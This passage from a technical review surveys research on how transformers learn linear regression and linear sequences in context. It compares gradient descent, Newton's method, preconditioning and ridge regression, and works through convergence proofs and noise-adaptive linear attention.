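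In the nonlinear task, the state follows $h_{t+1} = W g(h_t)$ plus noise, where $g$ is a small neural network. If $g$ is known, estimating $W$ is still linear regression, with $g(h_t)$ as the input. The transformer's feed-forward layers can learn $g$ during training, so the model only has to estimate $W$ in context. Probes could indeed recover $g$ of the current and previous states from early layers.

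In both tasks, the researchers gave their construction the right features, either stacked observations or the true $g$, and ran it for seven steps. Its error was close to that of the trained seven-layer transformers. This extends the account beyond plain linear sequences, although the model fitted in context is still linear.

The layer-replacement experiment showed that attention in these transformers was close to linear after the first layer. The linear approximation improved as the observations gained dimensions and the context grew in proportion. When the observations have few dimensions, the context often contains a close match for the current input, which sharp softmax weights can exploit. Such matches become rare as dimensions are added, so the network gains more from regression, for which linear weights suffice. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular,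 which probably helps by keeping the query-key products small and softmax attention nearly linear.

### Matching the mistakes

Some of the best evidence comes from few-shot regression prompts, where the sequence-trained models wrongly pair each label with the next input as well as with its own input. When von Oswald and colleagues applied ordinary least squares to the same correct and wrong pairs, its error first rose and then fell, much like the transformers' error.

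In these prompts, inputs and labels both have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is $Wx$ with $W$ orthogonal. With many examples, least squares would give $W$ on the correct pairs alone and zero on the wrong pairs alone, because a label carries no information about the next input. The two kinds of pair have equal weight, so the estimate approaches $W/2$. Its predictions have the right direction but half the right length, so their squared error is a quarter of what predicting zero would give.

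Agreement on an easy problem is weak evidence of a shared method, because many methods give the right answer there. Far fewer would produce the same early rise in error. Large language models sometimes show an early rise too when they receive examples in a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest wrongly bound pairs as one cause, but they demonstrated the mechanism only in their synthetic models.

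### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deep transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer for gradient descent. They compared them with a form of Newton's method that approximates the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k .$$

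If $M_k$ is already the inverse, the formula returns it unchanged. Otherwise each iteration squares the remaining error, $I - SM_k$, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by the same factor, $I - \eta S$, every time. In the example above, with $\eta = 0.5$, this factor is $1 - 0.5\times1.64 = 0.18$. If both methods start from the result of one gradient step, their forecasts are:

| Further iterations | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
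|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4198 | 0.4198 |
| 1 | 0.4954 | 0.4954 |
| 2 | 0.5090 | 0.5115 |
| 3 | 0.5115 | 0.5120 |

From this starting point, $k$ Newton iterations make the same progress as $2^k - 1$ further gradient steps. The advantage is larger for ill-conditioned data, which vary much more in some directions than in others. A gradient step must be small enough for the directions with the most variation, so progress in the others is slow.

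Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer causal softmax transformer to predict each label from the examples before it, in prompts of up to 40 noiseless examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They then froze the weights and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to see what the network could predict at that depth. They matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and separately the number of gradient steps, whose errors most resembled the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

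They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half the directions than in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the original data. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) compared trained transformers of 1 to 40 layers with steps of Newton's method on logistic regression.

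These results rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but they do not single out Newton's method. The network's layers also lined up with iterations of BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

A transformer with $k+8$ layers can provably perform $k$ Newton iterations. In the construction used for the proof, each token $j$ stores $Mx_j$, and the next layer uses these vectors as keys and values, so that attention computes $MSMx$. The error shrinks so fast because the keys and values improve as $M$ does. But the proof uses full attention, whereas the trained network was causal. Under a causal mask, every position would hold a different $M$, and the bias from early positions would return.

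The trained networks don't seem to have implemented the biased stack. Online gradient descent fits recent examples better than old ones. Fu and colleagues found this tendency in an LSTM, an older type of sequence network with limited memory, but their transformers retained earlier examples better.

### Preconditioning in the weights

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found a different source of speed. They trained three layers of linear attention, without a causal mask, on prompts of 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs. The inputs varied more in some directions than in others, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ was the same for every prompt in a training run. The learned query-key matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the loss approached zero. The network took gradient steps,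 rescaling each direction to compensate for its variance.

Their theoretical result is weaker than this experimental one. For networks deeper than two layers, they proved that weights of this form can make the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. They did not prove that these weights give the lowest possible loss or that training reaches them.

In this case the preconditioner is stored in the weights and is the same for every prompt, whereas Newton's method and the construction for sequences calculate theirs from the context. Fu and colleagues' ill-conditioned experiment distinguishes a stored preconditioner from a calculated one, because they chose new random directions for every prompt, so no stored matrix could have compensated for the ill-conditioning. The findings are compatible, because it seems that the trained weights store the part of the preconditioner that all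 prompts share and the network calculates the rest.

Ahn and colleagues also let the layers change the inputs as well as the labels. The trained layers then roughly replaced each input $x$ with $(I - \gamma S)x$, which shrinks the directions where the inputs are largest. Von Oswald and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in earlier few-shot experiments. The $S$ computed from the changed inputs is a cubic polynomial in the old one, so the degree of the polynomial can triple with each layer, whereas plain gradient descent raises it by one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed by implicitly approximating the inverse, and count this in favour of their claim. The same network can therefore be fairly described as using both gradient descent and a second-order method.

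### Why ridge regression fits so well

In other few-shot experiments from 2022, the algorithm that most closely matched trained transformers varied between gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Wide, deep networks approached the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighted by each rule's probability given the examples.

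For Gaussian data, the Bayesian prediction and ridge regression are the same thing. Suppose that $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that before any examples arrive each coordinate of $w$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The probability of $w$ given the examples is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}(y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big).$$

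The most probable $w$ minimises the squared error plus $\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$, which is ridge regression. The posterior is Gaussian, so this $w$ is also the posterior mean, which gives the lowest possible expected squared error. Any network trained to near the lowest possible loss must therefore make nearly the same predictions as ridge regression, however it computes them.

A deeper trained transformer might not optimise at all. It could instead store millions of candidate rules, weight each one by how well it fits the examples and average their predictions. With enough candidates drawn from the right Gaussian, its output would be indistinguishable from that of ridge regression, although it would never take a gradient step or invert a matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that ridge regression is the exact answer in this setting and gradient descent an iterative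 approximation to it, but still asks which one a trained transformer emulates.

The sequence experiments are slightly more informative here. Von Oswald and colleagues say the algorithm they identified is Bayesian inference under the correct prior, but ridge regression assumes a Gaussian $W$ and they drew orthogonal matrices. In one dimension, an orthogonal matrix is either 1 or −1. After observing 3 and then −2.9, a predictor that exploited this would estimate $W$ as −1, whereas ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives $-8.7/10 = -0.87$. Ridge regression was therefore not the best predictor on their data, and training for low error would not by itself have made the transformers resemble it. They resembled it anyway, perhaps because orthogonality is hard for attention layers to exploit.

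### Looking inside the network

Different algorithms, such as gradient descent and Newton's method, can reach the same final prediction through different steps, so predictions from each layer are more useful than the final one for telling them apart. But Fu and colleagues fitted the readouts that produce these predictions after training, so, as with probes, later layers may not use the information the readouts extract.

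Fu and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer with 32 numbers per token could match least squares on 20-dimensional inputs, but smaller ones could not. The inverse of a $20\times20$ covariance matrix has 210 independent entries, so the network probably didn't store the whole inverse in one token. This fits constructions in which each token holds only the product of the inverse with a vector.

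Comparing weights is more direct, because the weights determine everything the network does. It has worked well for linear attention, both in Ahn and colleagues' three-layer networks and in the compressed six-layer network. But a full transformer has normalisation and feed-forward layers between its attention layers, and very different weights can compute the same function.

Interventions test whether a component matters to the output. Replacing softmax layers with linear ones showed that the later layers of the sequence models could work without sharp matching, but not that those layers were preconditioning anything. A more specific test would be to locate the activations that seem to hold $A_t^{-1}s_t$, overwrite them with another vector $v$, and check whether the forecast changes to $B_t v$. It should if the network implements the construction for sequences, but there is no reason to expect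 this change in a network that averages stored rules.

Some work from 2025 and 2026 questions the evidence that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduces the one-step construction but warns against treating it as an explanation of how real transformers learn in context, because real transformers violate its assumptions. Two papers from 2026 look at simple linear regression, where the exact solution requires a division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that gradient descent suits attention because it performs this division through repeated multiplication and addition. Standard transformers can also divide using layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own spread. *In-context learning of closed form solution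 to simple linear regression task* (2026) notes that an earlier construction used this to compute the ridge solution in closed form.

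## When training on sequences finds the gradient step

The one-layer construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training starts from other weights and follows the gradient of the training loss, which may not lead to them. Zheng and colleagues proved that training does reach the construction on one kind of sequence, so the trained layer takes one gradient step on the in-context least-squares loss. They also proved that a layer can learn this step and still predict badly.

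### A layer simple enough to solve

Each of their sequences begins with a vector $s_1$ with real coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and continues without noise as $s_{t+1} = W s_t$. The matrix $W$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ drawn independently and uniformly from the complex unit circle for every sequence. Each coordinate therefore rotates by its own fixed angle at every step and keeps the same absolute value. The setup does not specify the distribution of $s_1$, and most of the results depend on it.

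The model is a single head of linear attention that divides its sum by $t-1$. It receives the three-part tokens $(0, s_t, s_{t-1})$, so it does not have to learn token binding. Zheng and colleagues trained it by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the next-token error averaged over all possible sequences. This removes sampling noise and overshooting.

For five-dimensional data, 150 weights affect the forecast. At the start of training, all are zero except those on the diagonals of two blocks. The block of $W_k^\top W_q$ that compares the current observation with earlier inputs is $aI$, and the block of $PW_v$ that writes earlier targets into the forecast is $bI$. The construction uses the same two blocks when it starts from $\Phi_0 = 0$, so the initial weights already have the right structure, and training has to preserve it and find the right scale.

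### Why the shape survives

An off-diagonal weight mixes one coordinate into the forecast of another. Training introduces such a weight if it reduces the average error, and whether it does depends on how the coordinates of the first element vary together. The gradient for the weight linking coordinates $j$ and $l$ contains averages such as $\mathbb{E}[u_j u_l u_r^2]$. If these are all zero, the weight stays at zero.

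Zheng and colleagues' moment condition ensures this. It requires the product of one coordinate and any powers of up to three other coordinates to have mean zero. The fourth and sixth moments that appear below must also be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as Gaussian ones, satisfy the condition. Two coordinates that are always equal do not, because $\mathbb{E}[u_1u_2] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2]$ is positive.

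Averaging over the random angles removes many of the remaining terms. A power of $\lambda_j$ averages to zero around the circle unless its exponent is zero, so only terms whose rotations cancel contribute to the gradient.

That leaves two numbers to follow, $a$ and $b$. Write

$$\kappa_1 = \mathbb{E}[u_j^4], \qquad \kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[u_j^6], \qquad \kappa_3 = \sum_{r\ne j}\mathbb{E}[u_j^2u_r^4],$$

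and, for training sequences of length $T$,

$$h = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2}\frac1k, \qquad c_1 = (T-2)(\kappa_2 + h\kappa_3), \qquad c_2 = (T-2)\kappa_1 .$$

With $\tau$ for training time, the two numbers change according to

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b\,(c_2 - c_1ab), \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a\,(c_2 - c_1ab).$$

If both are positive and their product is below $c_2/c_1$, both grow. If the product is above $c_2/c_1$, both shrink.

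These are also the equations for gradient flow on the much simpler loss $\tilde\ell(a,b) = (c_2 - c_1ab)^2/(2c_1)$. This loss is not convex. If $(a,b)$ is a minimum, so is $(-a,-b)$, but the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, is not. In general, gradient descent on a non-convex loss can stop at a poor solution. Zheng and colleagues ruled this out with a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the slope from below by the amount of loss still to be removed:

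$$\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial a}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial b}\Big)^2 \ge 2c_1(a^2+b^2)\big(\tilde\ell - \min\tilde\ell\big).$$

The slope can be zero only at a minimum or at $a = b = 0$. Starting weights with $a = -b$ are an exception, because the equations then take both numbers to zero. From any other start, training converges to

$$ab = \frac{c_2}{c_1} = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2 + h\kappa_3} .$$

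The final values of $a$ and $b$ depend on their starting values, but the forecast depends only on their product. The equations keep $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so we can work out the final values from the starting ones. Suppose the target product is 0.2. From $(0.1, 0.1)$, both numbers rise to about 0.447. From $(0.5, 1.5)$, they fall to about 0.14 and 1.42.

At position $t$, the trained layer takes one gradient step on $L_t$, starting from zero, with step size $ab/(t-1)$. This is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, and training reached it with every weight trainable.

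### An optimiser that predicts badly

The accuracy of the forecast depends on the step size. In a long context, contributions from other coordinates average out because they turn at different rates. The layer's forecast for coordinate $j$ is then $ab\,u_j^2$ times the true next value. A perfect forecast would need $ab = 1/u_j^2$, but $ab$ is fixed after training, while $u_j$ changes with every sequence.

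Training settles on the best compromise. The true value has size $u_j$ and the forecast has size $ab\,u_j^3$, so the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_j - ab\,u_j^3)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[u_j^2] - 2ab\,\kappa_1 + (ab)^2\kappa_2 ,$$

which is smallest at $ab = \kappa_1/\kappa_2$. For Gaussian coordinates with variance $\sigma^2$, the fourth moment is $3\sigma^4$ and the sixth is $15\sigma^6$, which gives

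$$ab = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

The ratio of the forecast to the true value is $u_j^2/(5\sigma^2)$, which averages one fifth because $\mathbb{E}[u_j^2] = \sigma^2$. The forecast is 20 per cent of the true value for a coordinate that starts at $\sigma$, 80 per cent for one that starts at $2\sigma$, and 180 per cent for one that starts at $3\sigma$. The step has to be small because a larger step would produce very large errors on the rare large coordinates.

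A longer context doesn't help, because every observation of a coordinate has the same size as the first, so a thousand observations repeat one random draw of $u_j^2$. Least squares would cancel this factor by division, but one layer of linear attention cannot divide.

The average ratio makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because the smallest ratios belong to coordinates near zero, which contribute little to the error. With $ab = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, the formula gives an average squared error of $0.4\sigma^2$, which is 60 per cent less than the error from always predicting zero. The layer has therefore learned something useful about $W$, though an exact answer was possible on noiseless data.

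### First elements for which one step is enough

Zheng and colleagues also worked out when the learned step does recover the sequence. Given the moment condition, it succeeds in long contexts if and only if

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2}\Big(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_is_i^*\Big)s_t \to s_t$$

for every first element and every $W$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The matrix in brackets has to act on $s_t$ like multiplication by the same constant in every sequence, because the trained weights can only undo a constant.

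In their successful example, the first element is sparse, with one randomly chosen coordinate equal to $c$ or $-c$ and the others zero. Then $\kappa_1 = c^4/d$, $\kappa_2 = c^6/d$ and $\kappa_3 = 0$, so $ab = 1/c^2$. The bracketed matrix multiplies the nonzero coordinate by $c^2$ and the step size divides it by $c^2$, so the forecast is exact.

The fixed size seems to matter more than the zeros. If every coordinate were independently $c$ or $-c$, the moment condition would still hold and $ab$ would still approach $1/c^2$ for long training sequences. In long contexts, the forecast would approach the truth for almost every $W$. The exceptions are matrices in which two coordinates turn through the same angle. Gaussian coordinates, however, vary in size from sequence to sequence.

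The simulations agree with these calculations. Zheng and colleagues trained on 10,000 sequences of length 100 in five dimensions and tested on another 10,000, using ordinary gradient descent for 200 passes. They started $(a,b)$ at $(0.1,0.1)$, $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(2,2)$. For Gaussian first elements with $\sigma$ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2, the product approached $1/(5\sigma^2)$ and the forecasts averaged a fifth of the true values. For sparse first elements, the product approached $1/c^2$ and the layer recovered the sequences. For Gaussian sequences of length five, where the $\kappa_3$ term matters, the simulation with $\sigma = 1$ matched the full formula, which predicts a product of 0.134 instead of 0.2.

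They also replaced the diagonal start with small random weights, which the proof does not cover. The trained matrices still had the same diagonal structure, although the diagonal entries were no longer all equal, and the test results did not change. This is reassuring because, of the proof's assumptions, the diagonal start comes closest to assuming the result. The evidence is limited to small simulations with one random seed.

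### When every sequence starts with the same vector

Sander and colleagues earlier studied the same layer and the same kind of $W$, but started every sequence with a vector of ones, which they compare to a start-of-sentence marker. All coordinates then have the same size in every sequence, which should suit a single gradient step. But the moment condition fails, because any product of ones averages to one.

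Sander and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the weights. They forced every block that affects the forecast to remain a multiple of the identity and calculated which multiples minimise the loss. The best layer of this form takes one gradient step from zero. They did not prove that training reaches it. Zheng and colleagues later did so under a weaker restriction, in which training ignores the off-diagonal gradients of the two main blocks. The product of the two scales then converges to

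$$ab = \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)h},$$

which approaches one as the training sequences get longer and $h$ shrinks towards zero. In that limit, the forecast is correct.

Without the restriction, the result changes. Zheng and colleagues proved that at the diagonal solution some off-diagonal weights have nonzero gradients, so training cannot settle there. In their simulation, the two main blocks became dense matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ with strong diagonals, and the forecast took the form

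$$\hat s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} M_2\,s_{i+1}s_i^*\,M_1\,s_t .$$

This is a gradient step with a learned matrix on each side, a form of preconditioning. They did not derive the limiting matrices, so for this first element the proof shows only what training does not find. Sander and colleagues' result describes the best layer of a restricted form, and training without that restriction departs from that form.

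Their layer also differs from Zheng and colleagues' in that it does not divide the attention sum by $t-1$, so the same step size has to work for short and long contexts. The best value is about $3/(2T_{\max})$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest context in training. In long sequences, the forecast at position $T$ is therefore roughly $1.5\,T/T_{\max}$ times the true value. It is half the true value a third of the way through, correct at two thirds and 50 per cent too large at the end. About a quarter of the squared error remains, even though the layer takes an exact gradient step with the best step size.

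The form of $W$ matters too. With ordinary tokens, $s_t$ alone, and independent diagonal entries, Sander and colleagues' multi-head layer learned the division-like rule described earlier. They then paired each entry with its complex conjugate, so that $W$ rotates pairs of real coordinates. Weights with zero loss can now use a formula from trigonometry. If $R$ rotates the plane by an angle $\theta$, then $R^2 = 2\cos\theta\,R - I$, and so

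$$s_{T+1} = 2\cos\theta\, s_T - s_{T-1}.$$

A seemingly small change to the family of matrices changes the algorithm. The product of neighbouring elements supplies $\cos\theta$. The new algorithm needs only half as many heads as dimensions and, like the earlier rule, uses just the last two elements of the context.

The convergence theory for ordinary tokens is also less complete. If the position weights are fixed at their best values, gradient flow on the remaining weights reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. If training also adjusts the weight on the last token, global convergence is an open problem even for sequences with $T_{\max} = 2$. Sander and colleagues proved it only for one-dimensional data, where the loss is $(pab-1)^2$, and only from starting points with $|pab-1| < 1$. Zheng and colleagues' equations involve the product of two numbers, and adding a third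 factor makes the general problem hard. In experiments with random starting weights, training still reached arbitrarily small loss.

As evidence that such sequences are related to language, Sander and colleagues fitted a separate matrix to each run of five tokens from *Moby-Dick*, using the token vectors of the language model GPT-2. About four times as many runs could not be fitted exactly after they shuffled the tokens. But the vectors have 1,280 dimensions, so four transitions can nearly always be fitted exactly unless the same token appears twice with different tokens after it. The comparison therefore mostly measures repetition and gives little evidence about whether text follows a linear rule.

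### Why one step works in few-shot regression

Gaussian inputs cause no such trouble in few-shot training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, studied one layer of linear attention trained by gradient flow on prompts of $N$ noiseless examples. The inputs were independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Lambda$, and each prompt had a new weight vector $w$. From a suitable random start, with weights that are small enough and balanced between the layer's two matrices, they proved that training reaches a global minimum. On a new prompt of $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

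$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M x_ix_i^\top\Big)w, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I .$$

With many examples, the average in brackets approaches $\Lambda$. With long training prompts, $\Gamma^{-1}$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$. The two cancel and leave the correct answer, $x_{\text{query}}^\top w$.

The essential assumption is that all prompts have the same input covariance. Each prompt contains many independent inputs, so their average converges to a matrix that training has stored in the weights. In Zheng and colleagues' sequences, the corresponding average converges to a diagonal matrix with entries $u_j^2$, which differs for every sequence, so no stored matrix can cancel it.

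Few-shot training fails in the same way when the covariance varies, as this explanation predicts. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow still converges to a global minimum when each training prompt has its own covariance, but that the trained layer remains unreliable on new prompts. The errors can be large. In the formula for a fixed covariance, doubling every input in a long prompt makes the bracketed average four times as large, so the prediction is four times too large. In experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear layers performed better, especially when their training prompts had varied covariances.

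Even with a fixed covariance, the learned step is slightly inaccurate after training on prompts of finite length. For $\Lambda = I$, five dimensions and training prompts of 100 examples, $\Gamma = 1.06\,I$, so predictions are about 6 per cent too small however many examples a later prompt contains. During training, this shrinkage helps by reducing the error from unrepresentative samples.

Ahn and colleagues independently found the same matrix by studying the loss itself. They proved that, for one layer, weights that implement a preconditioned gradient step are a global minimum of the loss, and Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches these weights. Ahn and colleagues interpret the trace term as a regulariser that matters most when there are few examples.

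Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached a similar conclusion for noisy labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions. They rewrote the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's linear model and the ridge regression solution. The layer cannot invert a matrix, so it cannot reduce that distance to zero, and one plain gradient step comes closest. The result holds even for some nonlinear rules, such as random neural networks, where the layer still takes a gradient step on a linear regression loss.

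Their formula for the step size has the same form as $\kappa_1/\kappa_2$. In each case, training scales the one-step answer so that it is as close as possible, on average, to the right one. "Optimal" here means the best that one linear attention layer can do. In few-shot regression with a fixed covariance, that layer's answer is nearly exact for long prompts, but for sequences with Gaussian first elements it leaves 40 per cent of the squared error.

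### Relaxing the assumptions

Greater depth should help, since several layers can compute a preconditioner from the context, but Ahn and colleagues' multi-layer results do not prove that training finds such a solution. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the transformer instead performs several steps by generating intermediate results as new tokens and applying the same block again, so the theory covers repeated use of one block, not the training of a deep stack.

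*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that gradient flow converges for a multi-layer model that combines several types of input, but the loss in the proof depends on a single trainable number. The loss keeps falling and the number stays bounded, so the number must converge to the unique minimum. Training could fail in many more ways if each layer had its own weights.

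Sander and colleagues tested the effect of depth by experiment rather than proof, training one to six linear attention layers with layer normalisation on five-dimensional sequences. They dropped both the diagonal restriction on the weights and the assumption that the matrices $W$ commute (that the order of multiplication doesn't matter). The first few layers were competitive with the same number of gradient steps, but beyond three layers, gradient descent with a tuned step size was better by orders of magnitude. A full transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, outperformed gradient descent. The proofs for linear attention may therefore be of little use for predicting what training can achieve in standard architectures.

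Replacing linear attention with softmax can also change the algorithm. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) proves that one softmax attention layer converges when trained by gradient descent from zero on few-shot prompts. The rules that map inputs to labels can be nonlinear, provided they don't change too quickly and give sufficiently different labels to different inputs. Every input is essentially a copy of one of $K$ fixed vectors, and training adjusts only the block that compares queries with keys. During training, the query's attention moves onto the examples whose input matches its own, until they receive nearly all of it and the layer returns their labels.

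The layer retrieves a matching example from the prompt instead of fitting a function, so it can handle nonlinear rules but needs prompts long enough to contain a match. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as $K^3$. Their proof allows both the attention and the rule to be nonlinear, and the trained layer is no longer a gradient-based optimiser.

Two proofs from 2026 are more closely tied to optimisation. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that a trained layer converges to one step of rescaled gradient descent on a classification loss. Like Zheng and colleagues, it uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality to handle a non-convex training loss. However, a gradient-descent "teacher" supplied the training targets, so the layer learned to imitate an optimiser. The result is therefore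 weaker evidence that an optimiser would emerge from predicting data.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends convergence proofs for linear attention to methods that improve an agent's behaviour from experience. Earlier work on a simpler version of the problem had shown that weights of the right form keep that form during training. This is similar to how the diagonals are preserved in Zheng and colleagues' proof, but it does not show where training ends. The new paper proves convergence and leaves softmax attention and training on random samples as open problems.

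For more general sequences, researchers have proved more about what transformers can represent than about what they learn. The literature review in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) lists several convergence proofs for regression prompts, including some for multi-head softmax attention, but for autoregressive and dynamical data it describes approximation guarantees instead.

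In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave such guarantees for a family of noisy linear sequences. They proved that for a class of one-layer linear transformers, the error stays above a fixed level whatever the weights, so better training would not overcome this limit. The same limit does not apply with independent examples, which fits the contrast between Zheng and colleagues' result and few-shot regression. Transformers whose depth grows logarithmically can achieve error comparable to that of least squares, but whether training finds these deeper solutions remains unproved.

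## Noise and correlation between tokens

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume noiseless data, and the few-shot ones also assume independent inputs. Real sequences are noisy, and neighbouring elements are usually correlated. Noise changes which estimate of the rule is best, and correlation changes how much information each new token adds to the context.

The effect of noise depends on where it enters. In few-shot regression, noise in a label affects only that label. In a sequence $s_{t+1} = Ws_t + \text{noise}$, the noise becomes part of $s_{t+1}$, the input for the next step, and so carries into later states. Measurement noise changes what the network observes but not the later states. Noise can also appear only at test time, when the weights can no longer adjust to it.

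### Why label noise calls for a ridge penalty

For Gaussian data, ridge regression gives the Bayesian prediction. A direct calculation of the error leads to the same penalty without assuming Gaussian distributions. Suppose $y_i = wx_i + \varepsilon_i$ in one dimension, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $w$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ across prompts. Write $S = \sum_i x_i^2$. The ridge estimate with penalty $\lambda$ is $\hat w = \sum_i x_iy_i/(S+\lambda)$, and its error is

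$$\hat w - w = \frac{-\lambda w + \sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i}{S+\lambda}.$$

The penalty causes the first term by shrinking the estimate towards zero, and the noise causes the second. Averaging the square over $w$ and the noise gives

$$\frac{\lambda^2\tau^2 + \sigma^2S}{(S+\lambda)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. With several dimensions, the same calculation applies separately to each principal direction of the inputs.

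The right penalty therefore depends on the noise, and a wrong one can make the error much larger. Take $\tau = 1$ and $S = 20$. If $\sigma = 1$, the best penalty is 1 and the average squared error is 0.048. If $\sigma = 5$, the best penalty is 25 and the error is 0.56. Using the penalty of 25 on the cleaner data raises the error to 0.32. Using the penalty of 1 on the noisier data raises it to 1.14, which is worse than always estimating zero.

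A network trained at one noise level can store the right ridge penalty in its weights. If the level varies between prompts and the prompt doesn't state it, the best prediction for Gaussian data is an average of the ridge predictions for all possible noise levels, weighted by how probable each level is given the prompt. These probabilities depend on the labels, because large, scattered residuals make high noise levels more probable, so the best prediction is no longer a linear function of the labels.

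This rules out many of the algorithms from the previous sections. Gradient descent from zero is linear in the labels, whether it takes one step or many, and it stays linear with a preconditioner that depends only on the inputs. For any such method, only the average noise variance matters, and the best option is ridge regression with a single compromise penalty.

### A learned algorithm that adapts to the noise

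In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained networks on this problem. Each prompt had 20 examples with ten-dimensional inputs, its own weight vector and its own noise level $\sigma$. In some experiments, $\sigma$ was drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum that varied by experiment, up to 7. In others, it took one of two or three values. The networks had one to seven layers of single-head linear attention, with no causal mask, feed-forward layers or normalisation. Training was few-shot, and the error was measured only on the query.

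They first proved a fact about linear attention that holds whatever the weights are. A layer of this kind multiplies every token by the same matrix, which depends on the examples in the prompt. The same is therefore true of a whole stack, and after $k$ layers the tokens have the form

$$x_i^{(k)} = M^{(k)}x_i + y_iu^{(k)}, \qquad y_i^{(k)} = a^{(k)}y_i - w^{(k)}\cdot x_i ,$$

while the label slot of the query holds $-w^{(k)}\cdot x_{\text{test}}$. The network's prediction at every depth is thus that of a linear model with weight vector $w^{(k)}$. The vector can depend on the prompt in a very complicated way, but the prediction is always linear in the query's input, so these networks cannot fit a quadratic rule.

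The theorem also covers networks with random weights, so an implicit weight vector is not in itself evidence of optimisation. That depends on how $w^{(k)}$ changes from layer to layer. Vladymyrov and colleagues derived this change for diagonal weight matrices, which did nearly as well as full ones in most of their experiments. Four numbers then describe each layer. Two of them give GD++, the researchers' name for a method from earlier few-shot work. One of these controls a gradient step on the labels, and the other rescales the inputs to precondition the next step. Of the remaining two, one lets the labels affect the inputs, and the other rescales the labels using the labels themselves.

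With all four, the update to $w^{(k)}$ resembles gradient descent with momentum, which in its ordinary form is

$$u \leftarrow (1-\beta)u + \nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta u .$$

Here $u$ accumulates past gradients, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. In the network, the vector $u^{(k)}$ has this role, but matrices that depend on the prompt replace $\beta$ and $\eta$, and $w^{(k)}$ also receives a gradient term directly. The formula multiplies the direct contribution of $u^{(k)}$ by the sum of squared residuals from the least-squares fit, so this contribution is zero on noiseless data.

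The label-rescaling term changes each label according to

$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega\sum_j y_j^2\Big)y_i .$$

If $\omega$ is negative, large labels lead to more shrinkage. Label size is a rough measure of noise in this task, because the average squared label is $10 + \sigma^2$, but some prompts have large labels only because their weight vector is long. The measure is better in later layers, where gradient steps have already removed part of the signal and left something closer to the noise.

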